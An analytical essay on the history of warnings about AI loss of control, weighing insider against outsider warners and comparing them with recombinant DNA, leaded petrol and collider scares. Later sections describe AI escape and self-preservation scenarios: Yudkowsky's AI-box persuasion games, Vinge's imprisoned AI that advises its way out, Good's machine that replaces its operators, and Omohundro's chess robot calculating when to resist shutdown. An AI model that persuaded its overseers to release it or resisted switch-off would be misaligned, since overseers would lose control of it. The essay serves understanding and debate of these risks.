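# How AI risk's insider and outsider origins compare with past warnings

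## The question and its terms

AI risk, in the sense that concerns human survival, is the possibility that people will build machines more capable than themselves and then be unable to correct or stop them. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and a few founders of computing voiced it. For decades afterwards, most of the people who developed it into a detailed argument had no standing in AI research. Then some of the most eminent AI researchers took it up. Both sides of the debate treat this history as evidence. Believers point out that the field's own leaders have come to accept the idea, and sceptics reply that those leaders got it from bloggers and philosophers. Which reading is better depends on what happened, how far the researchers reached the idea by themselves, and how earlier warnings with similar histories turned out.

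The mathematicians Alan Turing (1951), Norbert Wiener (1960) and I. J. Good (1965) gave the early warnings. From the 1990s to the mid-2010s, the main figures were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and the main venues were the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, the blogs Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009), and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005). The convergence is the later move of leading AI researchers, including Stuart Russell (2014), Yoshua Bengio (2023) and Geoffrey Hinton (2023), towards a warning that people outside the field had been making.

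*When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* briefly states the warning in a survey of precedents by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. A system much more capable than people, with goals not aligned with theirs, might cause human extinction by trying to acquire resources or survive. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Someone can expect loss of control and still doubt that it would end in extinction, so it helps to note which of the two a person accepts.

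Lost jobs, surveillance and disinformation are separate matters, though public debate tends to treat them as one. The journalist Michael Rogers saw this happen with two letters, which he compared in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (2023): a 1974 letter on genetic engineering and the 2023 letter that called for a pause in large AI experiments. Each began with a fairly specific concern but soon became a proxy for a range of political, social and spiritual worries.

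### Insiders, neighbouring experts and outsiders

Whether someone who gives a warning counts as an insider depends on the recognised work they had done by the time they spoke. An insider has done recognised research or engineering in the field whose product the warning is about. A neighbouring expert, such as a statistician who warns about computers, has recognised work in an adjoining field. An outsider has no recognised work in either the field itself or an adjoining one.

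The philosopher Alvin Goldman defined expertise by truth rather than recognition in *Experts* (2001). In his account, an expert holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a domain, far more than most people do, and has the skill to answer new questions in it. Someone who is largely wrong about the main questions does not qualify, however well read. Using this definition to sort past warnings would be circular, because one would have to know who was right about leaded petrol before deciding who counted as an expert on it. Recognition is a shallower criterion, but one can at least establish when a person gained it.

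The date matters because a person's status can change. People switch fields, retire, or win recognition for work they began outside their own field. The geochemist Clair Patterson had no standing in toxicology when he attacked the accepted view of lead in 1965. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, counts him among four eminent scientists with long experience of lead whom the National Research Council left off its panel on airborne lead in the early 1970s. Patterson was a neighbouring expert in 1965 and arguably an insider a few years later.

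### Three simple patterns

A warning pattern is the order in which insiders and outsiders raised, carried, rejected or accepted a warning, together with how the warning turned out. Three cases from outside AI have patterns that are close to simple.

Insiders sometimes warn about their own work. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to splice together DNA from different species. Robert Pollack, a colleague at Cold Spring Harbor, worried that Paul Berg's hybrid molecules might carry tumour-virus genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg held off. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment: giving bacteria new toxin genes or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. According to the National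 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended that the work go ahead under strict guidelines, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

The insiders were less united than this suggests. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode as a precedent for AI safety work, Grace (2015) reports that James Watson signed the letter but soon changed his mind. Watson, Stanley Cohen (another signatory) and Joshua Lederberg then voted against the organisers' document at Asilomar. The letter itself was modest, referring to "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Berg said in 2015 that the committee had really thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that nobody could say the risk was zero.

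A warning from outside a field can also prove right when the experts an industry relies on disagree with it. From the 1920s to the 1960s Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory was funded by the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and others, maintained that lead was a normal constituent of the human body and that leaded petrol posed no threat to the public. Patterson came to the subject while measuring lead isotopes to find the age of the Earth, when he kept finding far more lead than theory predicted. In a 1965 paper he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times the lead of their preindustrial ancestors. Events vindicated Patterson, in the sense that his central factual claim proved right, whether or not anyone prevented the harm. According to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*, the lead going into American petrol fell by more than half between 1976 and 1980, and the lead in the average American's blood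 fell by nearly half.

Patterson was an exceptionally well-equipped expert from a neighbouring field, not an outsider. Kehoe's comparison groups had themselves been exposed to lead, as they were workers at a plant that made the additive and Mexican villagers who ate from lead-glazed dishes. Lead in the laboratory air and reagents made the measurements even less reliable. Patterson built an ultra-clean laboratory and measured the lead in ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice. Needleman notes that before Patterson's work, the health scientists Yandell Henderson, David Edsall and Alice Hamilton had already predicted a widespread rise in people's lead burden at a Surgeon General's meeting in 1925.

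Fields answer some outsiders and dismiss their warnings. In 1999 Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* that he feared RHIC, a new particle collider at Brookhaven on Long Island, might create black holes. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but started a bigger scare by mentioning strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by a committee of four that included Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, judged that established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe. It added that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had struck iron on the Moon about 10^28 times without destroying it. In 2008 Wagner and the journalist Luis Sancho sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory. An American court dismissed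 the suit that year, and Wagner's appeal failed in 2010 (Zyga 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). Both rulings concerned jurisdiction and standing, so neither settled the physics. By then RHIC had run for a decade and, Physics World noted, had produced no strangelets.

Wagner's label is open to some dispute. Zyga describes him as a retired nuclear safety officer and Physics World as a trained nuclear physicist, but neither mentions recognised work in particle physics. The bigger complication is that physicists had the same thought decades earlier. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, recalls that in the 1970s physicists at Berkeley considered whether their collisions might create a dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. A committee met in private and cleared the work in a one-page report dated May 1979.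 The laboratory director's office later had no record of the report. Physicists also criticised the RHIC reassurances. Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, attacked how colleagues had derived and used their probability bounds, though he granted that most people found the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets convincing.

The insiders overestimated the danger, the expert from a neighbouring field was right, and the outsider, as far as anyone can tell, was wrong. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how often each group's warnings come true, but they do disprove any rule that insiders' warnings come true and other people's do not.

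Anyone who compares AI with such cases is using them as a reference class, a set of past cases used to judge how likely a new one is to turn out a certain way. An insurer can count millions of drivers, but here the cases are few and somebody has to choose them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for episodes in which private actors had themselves restrained a risky technology, and found six that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. Grace observes that the biologists of the 1970s had no clear reference class either, and relied on intuition and speculation instead.

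### Seven questions for every case

With so few cases, a writer can make AI resemble almost anything by choosing which features to compare. Asking the same questions of each case limits that freedom.

1. **Who spoke first?** Often it is somebody other than the person the public remembers, as with lead.
2. **Was it a warning?** Wilczek brought up strangelets while calling a strangelet disaster "not plausible". A speculation counts as a warning only if the speaker thinks that harm could really follow and that people should take care.
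3. **Who carried it?** Pollack objected to one experiment; it took Berg's committee to turn the objection into a request to the whole world.
4. **How did the field answer?** It may calculate, ridicule, ignore or agree. It may also set a standard of proof. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, traces the lead industry's self-regulation to a principle that Kehoe laid down in 1925, which separated conjecture about harm from hard facts about it.
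5. **What moved the field, if anything did?** New measurements are one possibility and outside pressure is another. Rogers, who covered Asilomar as a reporter, remembers an implicit fear that Congress would impose heavier rules if the researchers wrote none.
6. **What interests did the warners have?** These can be mixed. Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force.
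7. **How did it turn out?** A disaster that never comes may mean that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. For recombinant DNA the first explanation looks better, because regulators loosened the rules over the years and still no disaster followed.

### What a warning's origin can show

A claim's origin can be evidence of whether it is true, though accepting or dismissing the claim purely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A warning is evidence of a danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. That difference depends on what the speaker knows, what they stand to gain or lose, and how they came to be in a position to speak.

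Insiders usually know best how the product works, but judging what harm it could do may take different training. Grace points out that judging the hazards of recombinant DNA often required expertise in virology, bacteriology and the epidemiology of infectious disease, which the scientists at Asilomar probably lacked. In the case of lead, the decisive knowledge was how to keep a sample clean, which a geochemist had.

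Incentives affect how readily someone would raise a false alarm. Biologists who ask for a halt to their own experiments give something up, so their warning deserves extra weight, while an industry's consultant would be expected to find its product safe whether or not it was. Patterson's warning also cost him funding. He wrote to Needleman that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation tried to buy him with research support, and that after he rebuffed them he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. People whose income or reputation depends on a danger being real have the opposite incentive, to raise the alarm.

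Selection is harder to see. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and reports that researchers working on human-level AI typically predicted it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. That finding is about timing, and AI Impacts concedes that the earlier dates might reflect better knowledge. But selection plausibly shapes opinions about danger too. Most people who think a technology is a menace do not make a career of building it, so calm among insiders partly reflects who joined the field. Alarm among people who work on the risks likewise partly reflects who chose that work.

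It is also hard to know how much weight to give the number of people who share a view. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and a rumour passed from person to person. In both cases, the extra voices add little or nothing. So it matters whether Bengio and Hinton reached their concern independently of the earlier writers. But even a researcher who first met the argument on a blog adds something beyond repetition by testing it against a working knowledge of neural networks.

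All of this is second-hand evidence. In Goldman's terms, a layperson may not have an expert's reasons for a conclusion but may still have reasons to think they are good. The appeal to origin is strongest where arguments are hardest to check, as in AI, where AI Impacts notes that there is no agreed method for calculating the risk. The source matters much less when people can check the argument themselves, so the point about the Moon's survival would have been just as good if Wagner had made it.

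Expert reassurance has the same limit, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the experts' safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that chance at one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Better credentials might reduce the part due to error somewhat. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second argument that does not depend on the first, since both would then have to fail. The CERN review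 by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, has this structure. Theory predicts that any microscopic black hole would decay almost at once. Even if the theory is wrong, dense stars have survived billions of years of cosmic rays that would have made the same black holes inside them.

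## The warnings of Turing, Wiener and Good

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer and started outside engineering. Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, argued in 1863 that people were creating their own successors and should destroy every machine while they still could. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas on the subject, begins with him. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, but they were writing about a new kind of machine that could learn.

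### Turing's two talks

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, disputed the common belief that people cannot make a machine to think for them. He gave the talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. Most of the talk was about how such a machine might learn. Turing imagined a teacher with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, who would train the machine much as a schoolmaster trains a pupil.

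Turing ended by considering the consequences of building these machines, assuming for the sake of argument that it was possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he thought they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He did not explain why a cleverer machine would end up in charge, or what would then happen to people.

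In a second BBC talk that May, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing was a little more worried. He said that even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake us, which worries nobody. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He considered it a proper cause of anxiety but proposed no precautions, so the talk only just counts as a warning.

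### Wiener on purposes and speed

In a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, Wiener, a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a reason why a machine might do great harm without any wish to. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) presented the argument in *Science* the following May.

Wiener began with evidence that machines can surprise their makers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then picks the move with the highest score. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those. IBM had a checkers program of this type, and he reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly outplay their programmers.

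Wiener also worried about speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so only long after it had finished its task. An off switch does not solve this, because an operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position.

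Wiener then warned that a machine's instructions may not match what people want. A bottle factory set to maximise output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. The makers of a machine for nuclear war would have to train it on war games, because they could not train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener saw the same problem in *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

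He also compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete obedience, and a clever Greek slave must often have run his Roman master's affairs. His argument about purposes does not depend on this analogy, which is weaker because the Greek had wishes of his own and a machine may have none.

Wiener had been thinking along these lines for at least a decade. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, his 1949 essay for *The New York Times* predicted that machines would do what we ask of them rather than what we ought to ask. The editor turned down two drafts. In U.S. News & World Report's interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener agreed that computers might get the upper hand and called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". He blamed the people who would hand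 over decisions without working out what they wanted.

### Samuel's reply

Wiener had used as evidence the checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM, and Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, breakdowns aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

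Wiener could have accepted most of this. The bottle factory has no will either, and it ruins its owner because it does what he told it to do. The genies in Wiener's stories are dangerous because they take wishes literally. Samuel's remark about subsidiary intentions even describes how the trouble would arise. A programmer who specifies victory on points also gets whatever intermediate aims lead to points, without having chosen them.

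"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can also mean either that a machine's inputs determine its output or that its programmer could have predicted that output. The first is true of a checkers program, whose code and record of past games determine its weights. But the programmer could not necessarily have known those weights, or the moves they would produce, beforehand. If he could, the program would probably not have beaten him. Wiener had raised the slogan at the start of his article and rejected it because people wrongly take it to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

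Samuel's reply answers Butler's picture of machines as a rival race, and the slave analogy. It also puts responsibility on the programmer, as Wiener did. But to answer the main argument, Samuel would have had to show either that operators can always step in soon enough or that people can state their purposes completely. The first was close to true of the machines he knew. A checkers program can do no harm in the time it takes someone to walk over and switch it off. So he had good reason to be calm about the computers of 1960, but much less reason when it came to learning machines in general.

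Samuel's employer, IBM, had an obvious interest in the matter. Freethink reproduces a newspaper page from 1960 with a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat from electronic brains. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". But he kept this opinion long after he left IBM for Stanford. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later fears as "an almost paranoid obsession" that events had largely not justified. Sincere disagreement explains his consistency better than loyalty to IBM does.

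In the 1981 comment, Samuel also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, partly because he thought they would always be far less complex than the brain. Samuel took this as a sign that Wiener had changed his mind. But in the passage Samuel quoted, Wiener already saw the danger in machines that embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings", which is very close to the 1960 argument. His view of how much machines would be able to do changed more.

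### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good asked what would happen once machines could do the work of the people who design them. He first raised the question at the end of a lecture on artificial neurons at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that somebody builds a good enough machine for, say, $100 million and has it design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology. The result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He wrote that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

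Good also suspected that the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many, because an artificial brain would be of little use until it was near a critical size. He favoured more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

The better-known version came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He then argued as follows.

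1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps follow from the definition. The third needs an assumption that Good did not state, about how the gains change from one round to the next. Suppose the first redesign brings a gain of *g*, and each later one brings a fixed multiple *r* of the gain before it. The total is then

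*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + *gr*³ + …

If *r* is 1 or more, the total improvement grows without limit. If *r* is less than 1, the total never exceeds *g*/(1 − *r*), so when *r* is one half, it is at most twice the first improvement. The rounds must also be quick for the process to be an "explosion". Good's definition guarantees that a machine can improve on human designs, but not that each improvement will be as easy as the last.

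The mathematician John von Neumann had described a similar condition in 1949. In a lecture that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he proposed a critical level of complexity for automata that build other automata. Each generation would be simpler than the last below that level, but above it the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more capable than itself.

Good concluded that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when they quote the passage. The condition is nearly circular, because if people have to learn from the machine how to control it, they must be able to trust its advice before they have control. Good offered no method for making a machine docile.

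Good nevertheless used the 1965 paper mainly to argue for building such a machine, and opened it with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He cited another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He added that this value could be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

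By 1970 Good was paying more attention to the danger. His paper *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with it, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He also took up Turing's passing suggestion that people could cut the power. In the passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, the machine recommends who should operate it, advises paying them well and picks older men who would not worry about losing their posts. Later it replaces them with robots, without ever having to resist them. Wiener had feared that nobody would know when to use the switch, whereas Good argued that a clever enough adviser could arrange for nobody to be in a position to use it. He concluded that people must watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. He did not explain why a machine would want to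 stay switched on, which later writers outside the field tried to do.

Good seems to have become more pessimistic in old age. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), excerpted in Gizmodo, the documentary film-maker James Barrat reports an unpublished autobiographical statement from 1998 in which Good, writing about himself in the third person, returned to his opening line of 1965. He now suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction", and thought international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. The evidence comes through Barrat but consists of Good's own words. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959 and had only changed his view of how likely people were to avoid it.

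### How far they were insiders

None of the three fits the label neatly, partly because artificial intelligence only got its name in the mid-1950s, when John McCarthy and others organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually counted as the field's beginning. Turing had died two years before the workshop. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* notes that AI researchers value their intellectual descent from him, although his reputation as a genius rests on other work. Still, he helped to found computing and had written directly on machine intelligence. He was as much of an insider as anyone could be in 1951, rather as Svante Arrhenius was when he calculated the effect of carbon dioxide on climate in the 1890s.

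Wiener's standing came from cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines. Bynum writes in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener and several colleagues developed the field during the Second World War while designing an anti-aircraft gun. This made Wiener an insider in automatic control, but the founders of AI did not count him as one of their own. In a review of a book on AI's history, McCarthy wrote that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Relative to AI, then, Wiener was an expert in a neighbouring field, partly because McCarthy chose to separate the two.

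Good was a statistician and, according to a passage on Bookmate, had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He followed AI research closely enough to criticise it. In his 1959 lecture, he complained that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an artificial neural network called the perceptron, had withdrawn his theorems and not properly reported his experiments. But Good's contribution to the field was mostly speculation, so he too was a neighbouring expert.

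Founders of computing raised the alarm. Samuel, the undoubted AI insider in the 1960 exchange, replied at length that there was nothing to fear. It would therefore be misleading to say that AI's founders raised the alarm and their successors forgot it.

The three warnings were not fully independent. Turing and Good had worked together, and Good mentions in the 1959 lecture something Wiener told him about early research on neurons. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. But their arguments differ a good deal, and Wiener's could be right even if Good's intelligence explosion never happened.

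Their distance from the Dartmouth group did not make them worse judges of the technology. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and be highly skilled with language. That is a fair description of the systems that dominate AI in the 2020s, though his predicted dates were much less accurate.

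### Why no research programme followed

Nobody seems to have started Good's association, and for decades no group of AI researchers focused on controlling superhuman machines. Newspapers had covered Wiener's lecture, and *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) had put the question to readers of *Fortune*, so obscurity was not the reason.

The weakness of early machines explains much of the response to these warnings. Wiener's argument applies to a machine that acts faster than its operators can follow, in a setting where they cannot undo what it does. He thought the chess programs of 1960 played like fair amateurs, and he expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time. Clair Patterson could measure lead in Greenland ice, but a researcher who took Wiener's warning seriously could not have measured the docility of the machines he described, because none existed yet.

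This cannot be the whole explanation, because some leading AI researchers expected strong machines soon. Herbert Simon, who had been at Dartmouth, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Anyone who believed that had a practical reason to care about Good's proviso, however weak the programs of the time were. Perhaps these researchers believed it less firmly than they wrote it, or perhaps they thought, with Samuel, that a programmed machine could not get out of hand. Samuel is good evidence that real disagreement played some part, but he is only one man, and we can't tell why his colleagues were silent.

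Failed forecasts, though a popular explanation, don't explain why researchers first ignored the warning. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant sometime between about 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the end of the century. Researchers were already ignoring the warning before either forecast had failed. Disappointment may well have discouraged them from returning to it in the 1970s and 1980s, after governments had cut funding for AI. Even then the record was mixed, since Wiener's friends had expected master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and a program earned a master's rating in 1983.

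The kind of program researchers were trying to build probably mattered more. They had divided intelligence into separate tasks, such as playing chess, proving geometry theorems and reading handwriting. A programmer can state the purpose of such a task in a sentence. A chess program that wins has done what its author wanted, so the gap Wiener worried about, between the stated purpose and the real one, hardly shows.

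The warnings also gave researchers little reason to change course. Wiener asked scientists to use their imagination and not to assume that faster was better, which is sound advice but not a research problem. Good recommended more AI research in his early papers, so a young scientist convinced by the 1965 paper would most naturally have tried to help build the ultraintelligent machine it described.

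Machines in the 1960s were weak and did narrow tasks, which seems enough to explain why the warnings were neglected then. Disagreement also seems to have contributed, and failed forecasts seem to be one reason the neglect lasted. None of these explanations involves anyone refuting Wiener or Good, so the long neglect is poor evidence that the field had examined the danger and found it small.

### Scattered successors

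In the meantime the idea appeared mostly in fiction. Good had already found it curious that people so seldom discussed the intelligence explosion anywhere else. *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), in which an arms race produces a computer that takes over the planet, and Thomas Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program fakes its own death to gather strength in secret. The novelists explored details, such as deception and international rivalry, that scientists had barely discussed.

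Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, took up Wiener's theme in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*. He warned that it is risky to let servants choose the means when we do not understand their methods, since we may discover too late that they have misread our goals. He also warned of programs designed to make themselves ever more powerful. Minsky was an unquestioned insider who accepted much of what Samuel had denied, but he did so in a science-fiction book and built no research on it.

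The roboticist Hans Moravec, another insider, agreed in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but he drew the opposite lesson. He thought humanity had little choice but to build them, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would destroy a culture that had stopped growing.

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science and was better known as a novelist, so he belongs with the neighbouring experts. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that very few people had foreseen the singularity in the 1950s, and he credited Good with recognising some of its implications in the 1960s. He also argued that locking up a superhuman machine would not work. He compared it to a person confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up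 with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. By then people regularly discussed such arguments on the Extropians mailing list, which had started two years earlier.

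## The forums and institutes outside the field

Most of the people who turned Wiener's and Good's warnings into a detailed case started out as enthusiasts for technology. The Extropians, who ran an email list from 1991, hoped it would give people far longer lives and better minds. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a post introducing two essays on the group, calls them techno-optimists and libertarians. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler and, while still in his teens, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also names Marvin Minsky as a member, so the group had some contact with AI research.

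### From enthusiasm to alarm

Yudkowsky had no degree and taught himself. In March 1999 he announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, he wrote that they wanted it "as fast as possible". A successor list called SL4 opened in February 2000. That July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The institute moved from Atlanta to California in 2005, which some chronologies mistakenly give as its founding year.

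The institute's stated purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that reliably acts on human values, and at first he expected this to be fairly easy to achieve. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would not necessarily follow human morality. This change of mind deserves some weight because he gave up a belief he had wanted to be true. Later he had more reason to keep believing in the danger, since he worked for an institute that raised money to deal with it.

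Yudkowsky also tried to test Vinge's argument that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. In two experiments in 2002 and another in 2005, he played a confined AI in a text conversation, and another person played the gatekeeper who could let it out. All three gatekeepers let him out. By his own account he lost two later games, and he kept the transcripts private. The games are decent evidence that one person can change another's mind, but much weaker evidence about a real machine, since the gatekeepers had nothing at stake except the game.

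In 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a member of the list, describes Yudkowsky's growing enthusiasm at about this time for probability theory and research on biased thinking. The book became several hundred blog posts, which he published first on Overcoming Bias, started by Hanson in November 2006, and then on LessWrong, which he set up in February 2009 with those posts as its first material. The institute described LessWrong as a key place to find recruits. From 2010 he also wrote a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, through which several of the larger donors first heard of the institute.

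Bostrom took a more conventional route, founding the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. It gave ideas from the mailing lists an academic home. The two institutes remained close, and the Oxford one sponsored Overcoming Bias in its early years.

### Intelligence and goals

Turing assumed that cleverer machines would take control, and Good hoped that they would be docile, but neither said much about what such a machine would want. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used what he called the orthogonality thesis to argue that great intelligence would not necessarily keep a machine from wanting something terrible.

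1. Intelligence, in the sense that matters here, is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill to pursue any goal.
3. So more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake.

His examples were an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach and one whose only goal is to make paperclips.

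Bostrom had several replies to the objection that some things really are right or wrong, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would see this and act on it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, in which case knowing what is right would not be enough. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be brilliant at planning but lack the ability to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Even if we call the man irrational, he could still be very good at planning.

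The thesis is only about what is possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) stresses the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that an AI could be programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. An AI with monstrous goals might be possible and still very unlikely. To argue from possibility to danger, Bostrom added that simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build in than humane ones. That was natural to think in 2012, when people pictured a programmer writing the goal by hand. It is less obvious for systems that learn a great deal about human values from human writing. But a system can know what people value without caring about it, so the newer methods do not settle the question.

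### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

Computer scientist Steve Omohundro originated the argument that an AI with an odd goal, such as counting sand, probably wouldn't leave everybody alone. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them.

In a ten-minute talk to AI researchers in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) used chess as his example because it sounded harmless. He imagined a powerful robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire some, with little regard for whom it hurts in the process. It also has a reason to protect its goal,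 because a future version that preferred checkers would win fewer games of chess.

Let *N* be the number of games the robot expects to win if it keeps running, and *s* the chance that it can successfully resist being switched off. It expects *sN* more wins if it resists and none if it gives in, so it resists whenever *s* is above zero. If its designers subtract a penalty *C* for resisting, it still resists whenever *sN* is greater than *C*, which could happen if it expects to play for a very long time.

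The calculation applies only to a machine that chooses its actions by their effect on total wins and whose model of the world includes the switch. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it cannot take its switch into account. Samuel's checkers program was harmless for the same reason, and the argument does not automatically apply to every program with a goal.

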